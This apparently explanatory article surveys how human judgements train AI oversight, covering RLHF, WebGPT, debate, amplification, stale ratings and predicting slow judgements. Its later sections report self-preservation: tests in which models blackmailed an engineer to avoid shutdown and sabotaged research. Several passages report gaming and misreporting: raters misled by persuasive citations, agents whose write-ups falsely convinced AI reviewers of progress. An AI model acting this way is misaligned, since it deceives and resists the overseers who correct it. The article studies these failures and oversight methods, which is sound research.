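# Human-subject experiments for AI alignment: collecting the human judgements that train AI oversight

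## How human judgements become a training signal

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want. Nobody has managed to write down what people want as a complete set of rules, so developers mostly teach it through examples. They ask people to demonstrate a good answer or pick the better of two, and they train the system on the replies. Those replies are a kind of measurement, and they can be noisy, expensive or wrong. In human-subject experiments for alignment, researchers study that measurement by showing participants questions or model outputs and testing how well they judge them and what helps them judge better.

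The overseer is the person or group whose judgements decide what a model learns to do. Raters, whom a developer pays or recruits, do much of the daily work of judging model outputs. The two main ways a model can learn from an overseer are imitation training, which teaches it to produce what the overseer would have produced, and approval training, which teaches it to produce what the overseer would rate highly.

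### One model trained both ways

OpenAI applied both methods to a single question-answering system. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) started from GPT-3, a language model trained to continue text. The team wanted it to answer open-ended questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" by searching the web and citing what it found. GPT-3 could not do this at first because it had not learned the commands of the text-only browser the team had built.

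Contractors first answered questions in a graphical version of the same browser. They searched, clicked, quoted passages and wrote a paragraph-length answer, while the software recorded every command. The team collected about 6,000 of these demonstrations at roughly 15 minutes each, or some 1,500 hours of work. The learning algorithm then adjusted the model to give the same command as the person when shown the state of the browser at each step. This is imitation training, which treats whatever the person did as the right answer.

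In approval training, people compare answers written by the model. A rater read a question and two answers with their references, judged how well the references supported the claims, and chose the more useful answer or called a tie. Each comparison took about ten minutes, and the team collected about 21,500 of them, which amounts to roughly 3,600 hours of work.

A training run needs far more judgements than people can give, so the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict what raters would prefer. This method became common after a 2017 experiment with video games and simulated robots. The reward model takes in a question and an answer and outputs a single number. The higher the number, the more raters will probably like the answer.

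Nakano and colleagues used these scores in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, answers questions, and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to favour answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model it started as. The second method needs no further training. The imitation-trained model writes up to 64 answers to a question, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

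Raters preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the imitation-trained model's 58% of the time, and the best-of-64 answers to the imitation-trained model's 68% of the time. They also preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparisons were essential, since a model that only imitates people should not be preferred to them more than half the time unless it performs more consistently than they do.

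That 56% measures the raters' approval, which is not quite the same as quality. The raters did no research of their own, because independent fact-checking would have been difficult and subjective. They judged whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported each claim, and they struggled to spot subtle fabrications. Nakano and colleagues concede that this gives a model an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence. On a separate set of questions about popular misconceptions, the same model's answers were true 75% of the time, which is below human performance.

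The combination of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to a wide range of instructions. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for about 33,000. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 further prompts without human labels, because the reward model supplied the scores. Raters preferred the output of a model trained this way to that of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), developers still often use RLHF, along with a variant in which an AI rater gives the verdicts. The variant avoids the expense of human labels, but machine labels can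 be brittle.

### What each method assumes about the overseer

Imitation training assumes that the overseer can do the task. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observe in *AI safety via debate* that, with enough data, a model can match whatever process produced its examples, but can improve on them only by removing unsystematic errors. Paul Christiano describes another problem in the essay *Efficient feedback*. Most questions have many acceptable answers, but a database of human answers usually records only one. Training a model to copy that answer gives every other answer a score of zero, whether it is good or absurd. It also pushes the model to answer as a person would, even when a different approach might work better, such as writing in stiff, formulaic but clear sentences or admitting ignorance of something every person knows.

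Approval training requires less of the overseer, who only has to recognise good work. Irving and colleagues give the example of a person who could never control a simulated robot's joints but can still tell whether it has done a backflip. They compare the two methods to the computer science distinction between P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly.

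It is a strong assumption that raters can recognise good work. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write a piece of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x is the output being judged and ε is random noise. H is usually assumed to have desires consistent with some reward function. But the reward model learns from y, not from that function, so it also learns the effects of whatever else f introduces, such as a rater's preference for confident prose or ignorance of the subject. Random noise tends to average out over many ratings, but a systematic error in f remains, and training then steers the policy towards outputs that score well because of it. Casper and colleagues think that developers can address careless mistakes, but they class the possibility of misleading raters as a fundamental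 limitation, meaning one that cannot be fully overcome without replacing RLHF with a different method.

It also matters whose approval the model is learning. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, and they do not claim to have captured human values in general.

### When the overseer can neither do the task nor judge it

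Neither method works for some tasks. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call these tasks "beyond human scale" and mention economic policy and the security of a large computer network. No single person can demonstrate such a task or judge how good a proposed plan is. Developers could wait a few years to see how the economy grows, but that feedback would come far too slowly for training. If they instead train a system to maximise something easy to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, it may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

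Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise systems whose work they could not check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. The older one, from 2016, is about how to train AI well with a limited amount of human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as overseeing systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Judgements that take less time help when raters' hours are scarce, but if the raters lack the competence to judge the work, more hours from them may only produce more of the same mistakes.

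*Comprehension Audits* also reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Whether that is right depends on how broadly scalable oversight is defined. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) includes Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles, and AI feedback of that general kind is already common. The report of no use in production fits the more elaborate protocols better, and two of these recur in experiments with people.

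In debate, two AIs see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each AI only for winning. After training, the model can give its opening answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the rules with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The debater for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known either fact, and needs to follow only one of the many lines of argument the debaters could have pursued.

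Another example from the same paper shows how much a weak judge can decide in principle. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. The judge can only do sums and test one number at a time, so it can't check the total directly. But Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves is false too, and her opponent Bob says which. She splits that half again, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that debates between perfect players can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe to be much larger than NP. The proof assumes that the judge is a reliable algorithm. For human judges, they rely on a different claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and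 they say that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

Iterated amplification strengthens the overseer as the model improves. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the current model, and assembles an answer from the results. The model then learns to give that answer directly, and copies of the improved model help the person with harder questions in the next round. In its simplest form, this is imitation training in which the model imitates the person and the copies working together. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and the model learned them almost as efficiently as with ordinary training on the correct answers. However, a hand-written algorithm took the person's place, so the experiments didn't test whether real people can break up real questions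 this way.

### What the participants are there to do

Studies in this field recruit people for different purposes that are easy to confuse. In some, participants supply training labels, as WebGPT's raters did, and the model learns any errors in their judgements. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that there is usually no answer key for the questions that matter, since a developer who had one would train on it directly.

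Measuring how accurate judges are, unlike collecting their judgements for training, requires an answer key, which the researchers keep from the participants. No model has to learn from the results. Bowman and colleagues recruited ten people, in two groups of five, to answer hard multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, and then compared their answers with the correct ones. They recruited them through Surge AI, the data-labelling firm that also provided most of WebGPT's contractors, so the same workforce can do both kinds of work. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 human judgements to measure judges' accuracy.

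People can also act out an oversight protocol before AIs are able to run it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) describes earlier work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano at OpenAI, in which human debaters argued over simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Such a trial tests whether the honest side tends to win under the debate's rules, and which tricks let the dishonest side succeed.

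A good result in one of these settings does not automatically carry over to another. Ten careful participants may score well on questions with known answers, while a large pool of raters working quickly produces poor labels. A debate format may favour honesty among people only because people have little practice at lying, a worry Irving and Askell raise about their own proposal.

### Why the question calls for experiments

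Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, gave the general argument for this kind of research. If people answered every question about their values reliably and accurately, the only uncertainty left would be in the machine learning. But people do not always answer this way. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, notes that people's judgements of how wrong an action is can change when the question includes the word "morally". Whether a training method works therefore depends on human reasoning and bias. Irving and Askell write that such uncertainties "can only be answered by experiment".

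Judges' strengths and weaknesses matter more in debate, because debate may amplify them. If a judge drops a bias once somebody points it out, debate could produce better answers than anyone would reach alone. But training would reward debaters for flattering the bias of a judge who welcomes such arguments, and the answers could end up worse. Irving and Askell suspected that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails for those below it. They called this an intuition and did not know on which side people would fall.

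In 2019, "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" proposed that people stand in for the AIs in debates, because no model could then hold a serious debate in ordinary language. That reason no longer applies, since by 2026 Carro and colleagues could have Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. The uncertainty about the judge remains, and more capable models may add to it, because they can give wrong answers that sound right.

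Irving and Askell also guessed how much human judgement aligning a very advanced system might require. They could not rule out needing millions to tens of millions of short interactions with thousands to tens of thousands of people. At WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison, ten million judgements would take one person more than 800 years of full-time work.

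## Why imitation and approval training keep needing new human data

How much human judgement a developer has to buy depends partly on how long each judgement stays useful. Once people have sorted a set of photographs into cats and dogs, for example, anyone can use those labels for years to train any number of image classifiers. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano argues that human decisions and human approval often can't be reused this way as training data, so the overseer may have to supply new data for every new model, and sometimes several times while a single model is training.

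### Why a fixed set of ratings goes stale

Christiano's example is a system that answers questions in ordinary language. The argument runs as follows:

1. An open-ended question has too many good answers for anyone to list them in advance.
2. To give credit to all of them, a developer has to show people the answers that one particular model gives and ask for ratings.
3. The model's answers change as it learns.
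4. The ratings from the start of training therefore describe answers that the model no longer gives, and training needs new ones.

Researchers call the new ratings on-policy feedback, meaning judgements of outputs that the model now in training has itself produced.

Suppose a model begins by giving short answers with plain factual errors, and raters give those answers low ratings. After some training, it makes fewer errors but pads its answers with loosely relevant citations. The old ratings include hardly any padded answers, so a reward model trained on them will still score such answers, but the scores will be unreliable.

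People may also ask a machine different questions than they would ask a human. They may ask for clarification in ways that are rare between humans, or describe in detail the mistakes the machine keeps making. A database of human questions and answers will contain few such exchanges. Christiano suggests drawing training questions from real conversations with the system, which again makes the data specific to one model.

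Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a mathematical version of the claim that old ratings go stale. Write L(θ, π) for the average error of a reward model with settings θ when it predicts which of two answers a person would choose, and both answers come from the policy π. Let π₀ be the model whose answers people rated, and π₁ the same model after some training. Let θ₀ be the settings with the lowest error on π₀'s answers, and θ₁ those with the lowest error on π₁'s. Then

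L(θ₀, π₁) ≥ L(θ₁, π₁)

The inequality follows from the definition of θ₁, and the two sides are typically equal only at the first training step. Unlimited ratings of the original model's answers would give a developer θ₀, so buying more ratings of those answers cannot close the gap. In practice, the reward model's scores keep rising during training while the quality people see levels off or falls, a problem known as overoptimisation.

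Ackermann and colleagues base this on the assumption that the reward model cannot reproduce human preferences exactly, so it fits them best where it has the most data, at the expense of accuracy elsewhere. A reward model that captured people's preferences perfectly would never go out of date. Nobody has one, but it follows that better reward models should need new human data less often.

### Why imitation needs fresh demonstrations too

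Imitation training mostly avoids this problem for single answers to familiar questions, because a record of what a person did stays accurate whatever the model does later. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this does not hold for tasks with many steps.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model will meet the same kinds of cases in use as in training. A model that steers a car in a racing game can break this assumption, because its steering affects what it sees next. A good driver rarely points the car at the barrier, so the demonstrations include few examples of how to recover. If the model drifts towards the barrier, where it has had little or no training, it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations it was trained on.

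Ross and Bagnell show that the learner's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the demonstrator, can grow with the square of the task's length. For example, a learner that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going off course at each step, and never recovers, will spend an average of about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task. In a 200-step task it will spend about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course.

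Their remedy is to train over several rounds, gradually passing control from the expert to the learner. They tested it on the racing game Super Tux Kart with a human expert, and on Mario Bros. with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. The follow-up, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), aims directly at good performance in the situations that the learner's own actions lead to. The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. Demonstrations recorded beforehand are not enough for this method, so the expert must stay available during training.

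The same difficulty could affect a language model that browses the web. WebGPT's contractors probably rarely got stuck on the irrelevant pages that a partly trained model would open.

### What the repetition costs

Suppose a developer wants people to rate a million answers, at five minutes per answer and an assumed cost of $50 an hour. That would take about 83,000 hours, or roughly 40 years for one full-time rater, and cost $4.2 million. If 50,000 ratings were enough, it would take about 4,200 hours and cost $208,000.

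A million is more than forty times the number of comparisons that WebGPT's raters made. But if ratings become outdated, the developer has to pay for new ones. Five rounds of collection during training would cost about $21 million for the larger programme and about $1 million for the smaller one. A large AI company could afford either, while a university group might be able to afford a single round of the smaller programme.

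Christiano's main worry is how these costs compare with those of the alternatives. He thinks more human interaction during training generally helps with what he calls AI control (now usually called alignment), and several of the methods he finds promising use a great deal of it. If these methods cost much more than methods that need little human involvement, developers will tend to choose the cheaper ones, even if they are less safe. Cheaper feedback would therefore help the interactive methods compete.

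He also gives the more immediate reason that the expense already made experiments hard to run. For example, he knew of no work that used supervised learning (training on human-labelled examples) to teach a system to explain its own behaviour, and he thought the main obstacle was probably the cost of feedback. His proposals for reducing that cost include training an evaluator to predict people's ratings and asking people only about the most informative cases.

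### How much fresh outputs help

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists distribution shift, the mismatch between old ratings and new outputs, among the common sources of error in preference data. It suggests collecting data repeatedly as the model changes. Much recent research tries to avoid the need for these extra human labels.

Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons but weight each one by the probability that the current model would produce both answers, divided by the probability that the original model would. If the current model is ten times as likely as the original to give each answer, the comparison gets a weight of 100. The method beat standard RLHF on a summarising task and a chatbot task. It works less well as the model moves further from the original, because a few old comparisons then carry most of the weight and the estimate becomes unstable.

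Other methods update the reward model using information from the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model, because fully retraining the reward model every round would take too much computation. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates the reward model with comparisons between the newer policy's outputs and those of its predecessor. These techniques extend the usefulness of old ratings, but they collect no human judgements of the new outputs, so faults that people would notice only in those outputs can remain.

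Fresh outputs are also not always better training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested this with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a reward model. They trained three small models on pairs from an existing dataset or on pairs that the model had just written, with the same automatic rater labelling both kinds. They measured how often each model's answers beat a set of reference answers, correcting for length.

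| Model | Before training | After existing pairs | After its own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own answers as from the existing ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much. But after Zephyr had trained for one round on existing pairs, a second round on its own answers took it to 33.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on existing pairs. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from varied examples early in training and from high-quality examples later. If so, a developer could start with a shared dataset and save expensive fresh ratings for a model that is already fairly good. But the labels in this experiment came from a program and cost almost nothing, so the results can't show when fresh human ratings are worth the price.

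*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that the best source of outputs also depends on the task. A model's own outputs help most in mathematics and coding, while outputs from other sources help more with creative writing and personal recommendations. A mixture did better than either alone. This is partly good news for developers, because computers can often check answers in mathematics and coding.

### Learning goals instead of approval

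Many researchers objected to approval training because they thought human goals would be easier and cheaper to learn than people's judgements of individual answers. They argued that a system could use the plentiful existing evidence about how the world works and what people want to infer human goals, and then pursue them. One way to do this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from what they do.

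Christiano answers them in *Learn policies or goals?*, another essay on the website Arbital. He asks the reader to imagine trying to win the approval of an alien overseer. A sensible strategy would be to watch the aliens, work out what they value, and help them get it. An AI trained for approval can do the same with people, so it can use all the easily gathered evidence that a goal-learning system would use. It needs only enough ratings to confirm a few hypotheses, such as that the overseer approves of actions that lead to the outcomes the overseer wants.

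On this view, inferring human goals is one way for an AI to earn approval, and the AI can improve on it. If its model of those goals is only approximate, it can depart from the model when it predicts that people would object to the result. A system built only to pursue the inferred goals has no such reason to depart from them.

This reply is slightly at odds with *Efficient feedback*, since the cost of ratings should not matter much if a few are enough. But the reply assumes a system that can draw on a wide range of evidence about people, while the worry about cost applies to algorithms that need large amounts of data.

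### What pretraining changes

Today's language models are closer to the first kind of learner than the systems of the mid-2010s were. Before any human rates their outputs, they have learned from an enormous amount of text about what people like, dislike and consider wrong. Ouyang and colleagues therefore needed human labels for only a few tens of thousands of prompts. Pretraining weakens the claim that approval training needs huge numbers of ratings.

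It does less to stop the ratings from going out of date. In 2025, Anthropic found that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family at the time, behaved this way. They think the cause was largely a gap in the training data. Most of the feedback data meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless came from ordinary chat, while the tests had the model act as an agent, reading emails and using software tools.

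Kutasov and colleagues suggest that when training does not cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A pretrained model may have learned that people disapprove of blackmail, but that does not ensure that it will avoid blackmail.

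For part of the repair, the team added descriptions of software tools that were no use for the task to existing chat exercises, leaving the users' requests unchanged. Together with more varied background instructions, this made the model improve on the tests at a slightly but significantly faster rate. So new coverage does not always require new human judgements, though somebody first has to notice what is missing.

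### Tasks that a computer can check

Some tasks don't need fresh human ratings. A mathematics problem may have thousands of valid solutions, and a programming task even more, but nobody needs to list them if a program can check the final answer or run the code. The same program can check the model's output at any stage of training, at very little cost.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers that try to correct ten kinds of alignment failure in other models, including deception, excessive agreement with users, and giving in to attempts to bypass safety rules. Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour, and used scores on public benchmarks to improve it. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced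 human researchers who had up to eight hours each.

People still had to design the benchmarks, and a model can do well on a benchmark without being good in the ways the benchmark's designers cared about. But designing benchmarks is much less work than rating every new batch of outputs. Chen and colleagues contrast their ten failures with tasks such as scalable oversight, which have no such benchmark. When people have to judge whether an automated researcher has succeeded, their mistakes may go unnoticed.

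### Written principles in place of ratings

A developer can also write a description of good behaviour and have a model apply it. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The constitution mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially serious cases. A principle can apply to outputs nobody has seen, while individual ratings can do so only if a model generalises from them correctly.

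Kutasov and colleagues give some of the best evidence that this can work. They began with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but this only lowered the rate to 15%. Selecting the examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well. The team thinks this reward model was a poor measure of how an AI should behave in such a setting, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

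The results improved when the examples included reasons. The team had a model write responses under extra instructions encouraging it to think about its ethical obligations, then removed those instructions before training. The misbehaviour rate dropped to about 3%, and a larger set of roughly 85 million tokens (word fragments) lowered it to about 1%.

They then got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of quite different material, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Claude wrote the conversations from sections of the constitution and then revised its answers to fit the relevant section better. This revision mattered most, and without it the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

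People wrote the principles and designed the process but did not have to rate each response, which seriously challenges the idea that approval training must keep returning to human raters. However, Kutasov and colleagues did not compare their method with putting the same effort into new human ratings, so their results don't show how many ratings a constitution can replace. The tests also involve acts that almost everyone would call wrong. The team says its methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, where developers still need a way to make the rewards agree with the constitution.

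Such training may also fail to carry over to new situations. Writing in December 2026 for an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similarly disappointing results for a related technique, training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the final stages of training. Documents about badly behaved AIs made the model's behaviour worse in situations close to those described, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. Neither kind of document made much difference in more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits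 of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The two studies used different models and documents, and OpenAI calls its results early, so it is hard to say which finding is more typical.

Principles do not carry over reliably to new situations, so developers have to keep collecting judgements after writing them. Somebody has to examine how each new model behaves in each new setting, although automated tests can do much of that work when the misbehaviour is easy to recognise.

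### Where people are still needed

Human judgement is hardest to replace when no program can check the result and the written principles leave room for disagreement. Creative writing and personal recommendations are clear cases, because their quality depends largely on what people think of them. Another is advice in which two principles conflict. A constitution can require a model to be both honest and kind, but people may disagree about what that means for a letter to a dying relative.

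Training AI systems to give explanations also takes new human data. Christiano points out that the number of possible explanations is vast, that the right kind may depend on the system giving it, and that machines may explain themselves quite differently from people. Human-written examples are therefore a poor guide, and someone has to say whether a given explanation helped them understand.

Long research projects may be the most difficult to judge. AI raters can read far more work than people can, but Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose write-ups persuaded AI reviewers that the agents had achieved something when they had not. The reviewers' quality ratings sometimes had a surprisingly poor correlation with actual progress.

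Most work of this kind takes more than five minutes to judge. A careful rating may require research or discussion, and if each rating took an hour, even 50,000 of them would cost $2.5 million.

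## Using quick judgements to predict careful ones

A careful judgement can take hundreds of times as long as a quick one, yet the two often agree. If a video lecture has no sound, a viewer can tell within seconds that it is useless, and an hour of fact-checking would not change that judgement. A developer might therefore collect many quick judgements and a few careful ones, and train a model to predict what people would conclude if they took their time. In 2018, researchers at the University of Oxford and Ought, a research organisation, built a dataset to test this idea. The dataset was a poor test, for reasons they explain in their report.

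### Why a model should copy careful judgements

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) define a fast judgement as one that takes about 30 seconds or less and is easy for most people. A slow judgement may involve long reasoning, research, experiments or discussion. This resembles the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between intuitive "System 1" and analytical "System 2" thinking, but Evans and colleagues consider only how long a judgement takes and whether the person uses outside information, so a little algebra done in 20 seconds counts as a fast judgement even though it is analytical.

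Evans and colleagues think imitation training is a promising route to safe AI only if the model copies slow judgements. A model trained on quick judgements would repeat the mistakes people make in a hurry. But a system that made thousands of human-like slow judgements per second could do things no person can, and people could still understand how it reached its decisions.

Approval training has a similar problem. Clicks and "likes" on a lecture mostly reflect fast judgements, while a student writing a thesis would rather have the opinion of someone who had checked the sources. In the 2017 workshop talk *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Evans says that a system optimised for easily collected signals may do well at first, because these signals correlate with slow judgements, but that the two will eventually diverge.

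Slow judgements are expensive. Ought's project description, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, gives the example of a label that takes five hours of deliberation and research. At $50 an hour, it would cost $250, compared with about 42 cents for a 30-second judgement. Even a routine comparison of two chatbot answers can be slow if the question is hard. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters needed about seven minutes per pair.

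### Two tasks against the clock

Existing datasets of film reviews, court verdicts and scores for academic papers contained many slow judgements. But they did not include the same person's fast judgement of the same item, or record how long the slow one took. Evans and colleagues therefore designed two tasks.

In the Fermi task, participants made back-of-the-envelope estimates and were not allowed to look anything up. They judged, for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, or whether the population of Moscow multiplied by the angle between a clock's hands at 1:45 is less than 15 million. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. The correct answers came from the fact-checking website PolitiFact.

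Participants estimated the probability that each statement was true. They answered once when the fast period ended and could then revise their answer during two longer periods.

| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Fast judgement | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Medium judgement | 60 more seconds | 90 more seconds |
| Slow judgement | 180 more seconds | 360 more seconds |
| Judgements collected | 18,577 | 7,974 |
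| Participants | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |

People could stop early, so some of the "slow" judgements took less than 30 seconds.

For a pilot study, the team recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them a fixed amount plus a bonus for accuracy. The team found it hard to design incentives that produced honest effort. Participants could answer 50% to everything, which takes no thought and avoids large errors. They could also cheat by looking up the Fermi answers, and a larger bonus for accuracy would make that more tempting. For the main experiment, the team switched to volunteers from social media who wanted to improve their probability judgements. The volunteers had less reason to cheat, but half answered five questions or fewer on each task.

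### How well the algorithms predicted slow judgements

The algorithms had to predict what a particular person would say after deliberating, whether or not that person was right. Evans and colleagues chose this goal because many useful slow judgements, such as how helpful a book is to a certain reader, have no objectively correct answer.

The dataset included a slow judgement for every fast one, so the team hid some of the slow ones to imitate a developer who can collect only a few. Light masking left slow judgements for 10% of the person-question pairs in the training data, and heavy masking left them for 3%. For each judgement in the test, the team also removed the same person's medium judgement of that question, and removed the fast one 80% of the time, so the algorithms often had to rely on other people's answers.

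Several of them used collaborative filtering, which predicts how someone will rate a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The nearest-neighbour version used the answers of the most similar people. Another version, SVD, described each person and each question with a few numbers learned from the data, and combined them into a prediction. Neural networks did something similar but were also meant to learn how answers change over time. A simpler method, hierarchical regression, pooled everyone's answers to a question and fitted a trend over time, ignoring who had answered and what the question said.

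The table gives the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual slow judgements, so lower is better.

| Method | Fermi, all labels | Fermi, heavy masking | Politifact, all labels | Politifact, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
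| Always guessing 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

An error of 0.098 means that the best prediction on Fermi was typically off by about 31 percentage points, compared with 37 for always guessing 50%. On Politifact, no method did much better than guessing. The success of hierarchical regression is also a bad sign, because it ignores both the person and the wording of the question. The other algorithms should have beaten it if the data had contained patterns in either that they could learn.

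The results with heavy masking look more encouraging. On Fermi, SVD kept about two-thirds of the best method's improvement over guessing with only 3% of the slow labels. However, Evans and colleagues did not train the algorithms on the same few slow labels without the fast ones, so it's unclear how much the fast labels helped.

The pilot was closer to the choice a developer actually faces, because it fixed the total cost of human work and varied the mix of quick and slower judgements. A dataset with about two quick judgements for every slower one led to better predictions than a dataset with about ten for every slower one. Evans concluded that giving people time to research and calculate helps the models.

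The team also tested how well an algorithm could predict people's judgements if it knew the correct answers. Predicting that everyone would give the correct answer with full confidence produced errors of 0.216 on Fermi and 0.242 on Politifact, worse than always guessing 50%, because people are often unsure or wrong. Predicting the average probability that people gave to true statements when a statement was true, and to false statements when it was false, reduced the errors to 0.111 and 0.112. On Politifact, this beat every algorithm that didn't know the answers. Evans and colleagues took the result as a sign that a language model able to work out the truth would improve the predictions.

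### What went wrong

The team's first explanation is that the fast and slow judgements were too alike. The slow ones were more accurate, but by less than the team had hoped. In the pilot, only 5% to 13% of participants moved from one side of 50% to the other in any given period, and most used far less time than they had, which helps explain the small difference. On Politifact, the share of correct answers rose from 56% for the quickest judgements to 65% for the slowest, but the squared error tended to get worse with time because people's confidence grew more than their accuracy justified. The gain on Fermi was larger, from 59% to 79%, which suggests that extra time produces a better label only when people know how to use it.

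Skill was also hard to tell apart from noise. Evans and colleagues ranked participants by their accuracy on a random half of their answers and checked the ranking against the other half, but could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. Collaborative filtering relies on lasting differences between people, which rarely show up in a handful of answers per person. The answers also carried little information, because many were close to 100% on easy questions or close to 50% on very hard ones.

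Finally, each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, which is too few for an algorithm that starts with almost no information about language or the world to learn what makes a question difficult. The team tried the language models of the time, but these tended to memorise the dataset instead of learning general patterns.

Evans and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that need more research, where each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer. They also suggest collecting more answers per person, asking for richer responses than a single probability, and recording the steps people take while deliberating. They had started a task in which researchers judged how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but the volunteers supplied too little data.

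### When quick labels are worth buying

Even with better data, a developer would have to decide how to divide the budget. The simplest case is estimating an average, such as the average rating people would give a model's answers after careful thought.

Suppose the developer collects fast judgements of N randomly chosen answers and slow judgements of n of them, also chosen at random. The average of the n slow judgements is a fair estimate, but a noisy one if n is small. The fast judgements can show whether the n answers happen to be unusually good. If people gave those answers higher fast ratings than the whole set, their slow ratings are probably too high as well, and the developer should adjust the estimate downwards:

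estimate = slow average on the n answers + β × (fast average on all N − fast average on the n)

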